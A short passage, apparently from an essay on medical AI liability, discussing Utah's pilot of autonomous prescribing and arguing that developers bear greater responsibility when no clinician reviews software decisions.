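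The division is harder to defend when no doctor reviews the decision. Utah is running a pilot of autonomous prescribing, which Henry mentions in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, an account of the AMA's recent work. If software renews a prescription based on a study it has misread, there may be no clinician who could have caught the error, and the case for holding the developer responsible is much stronger.
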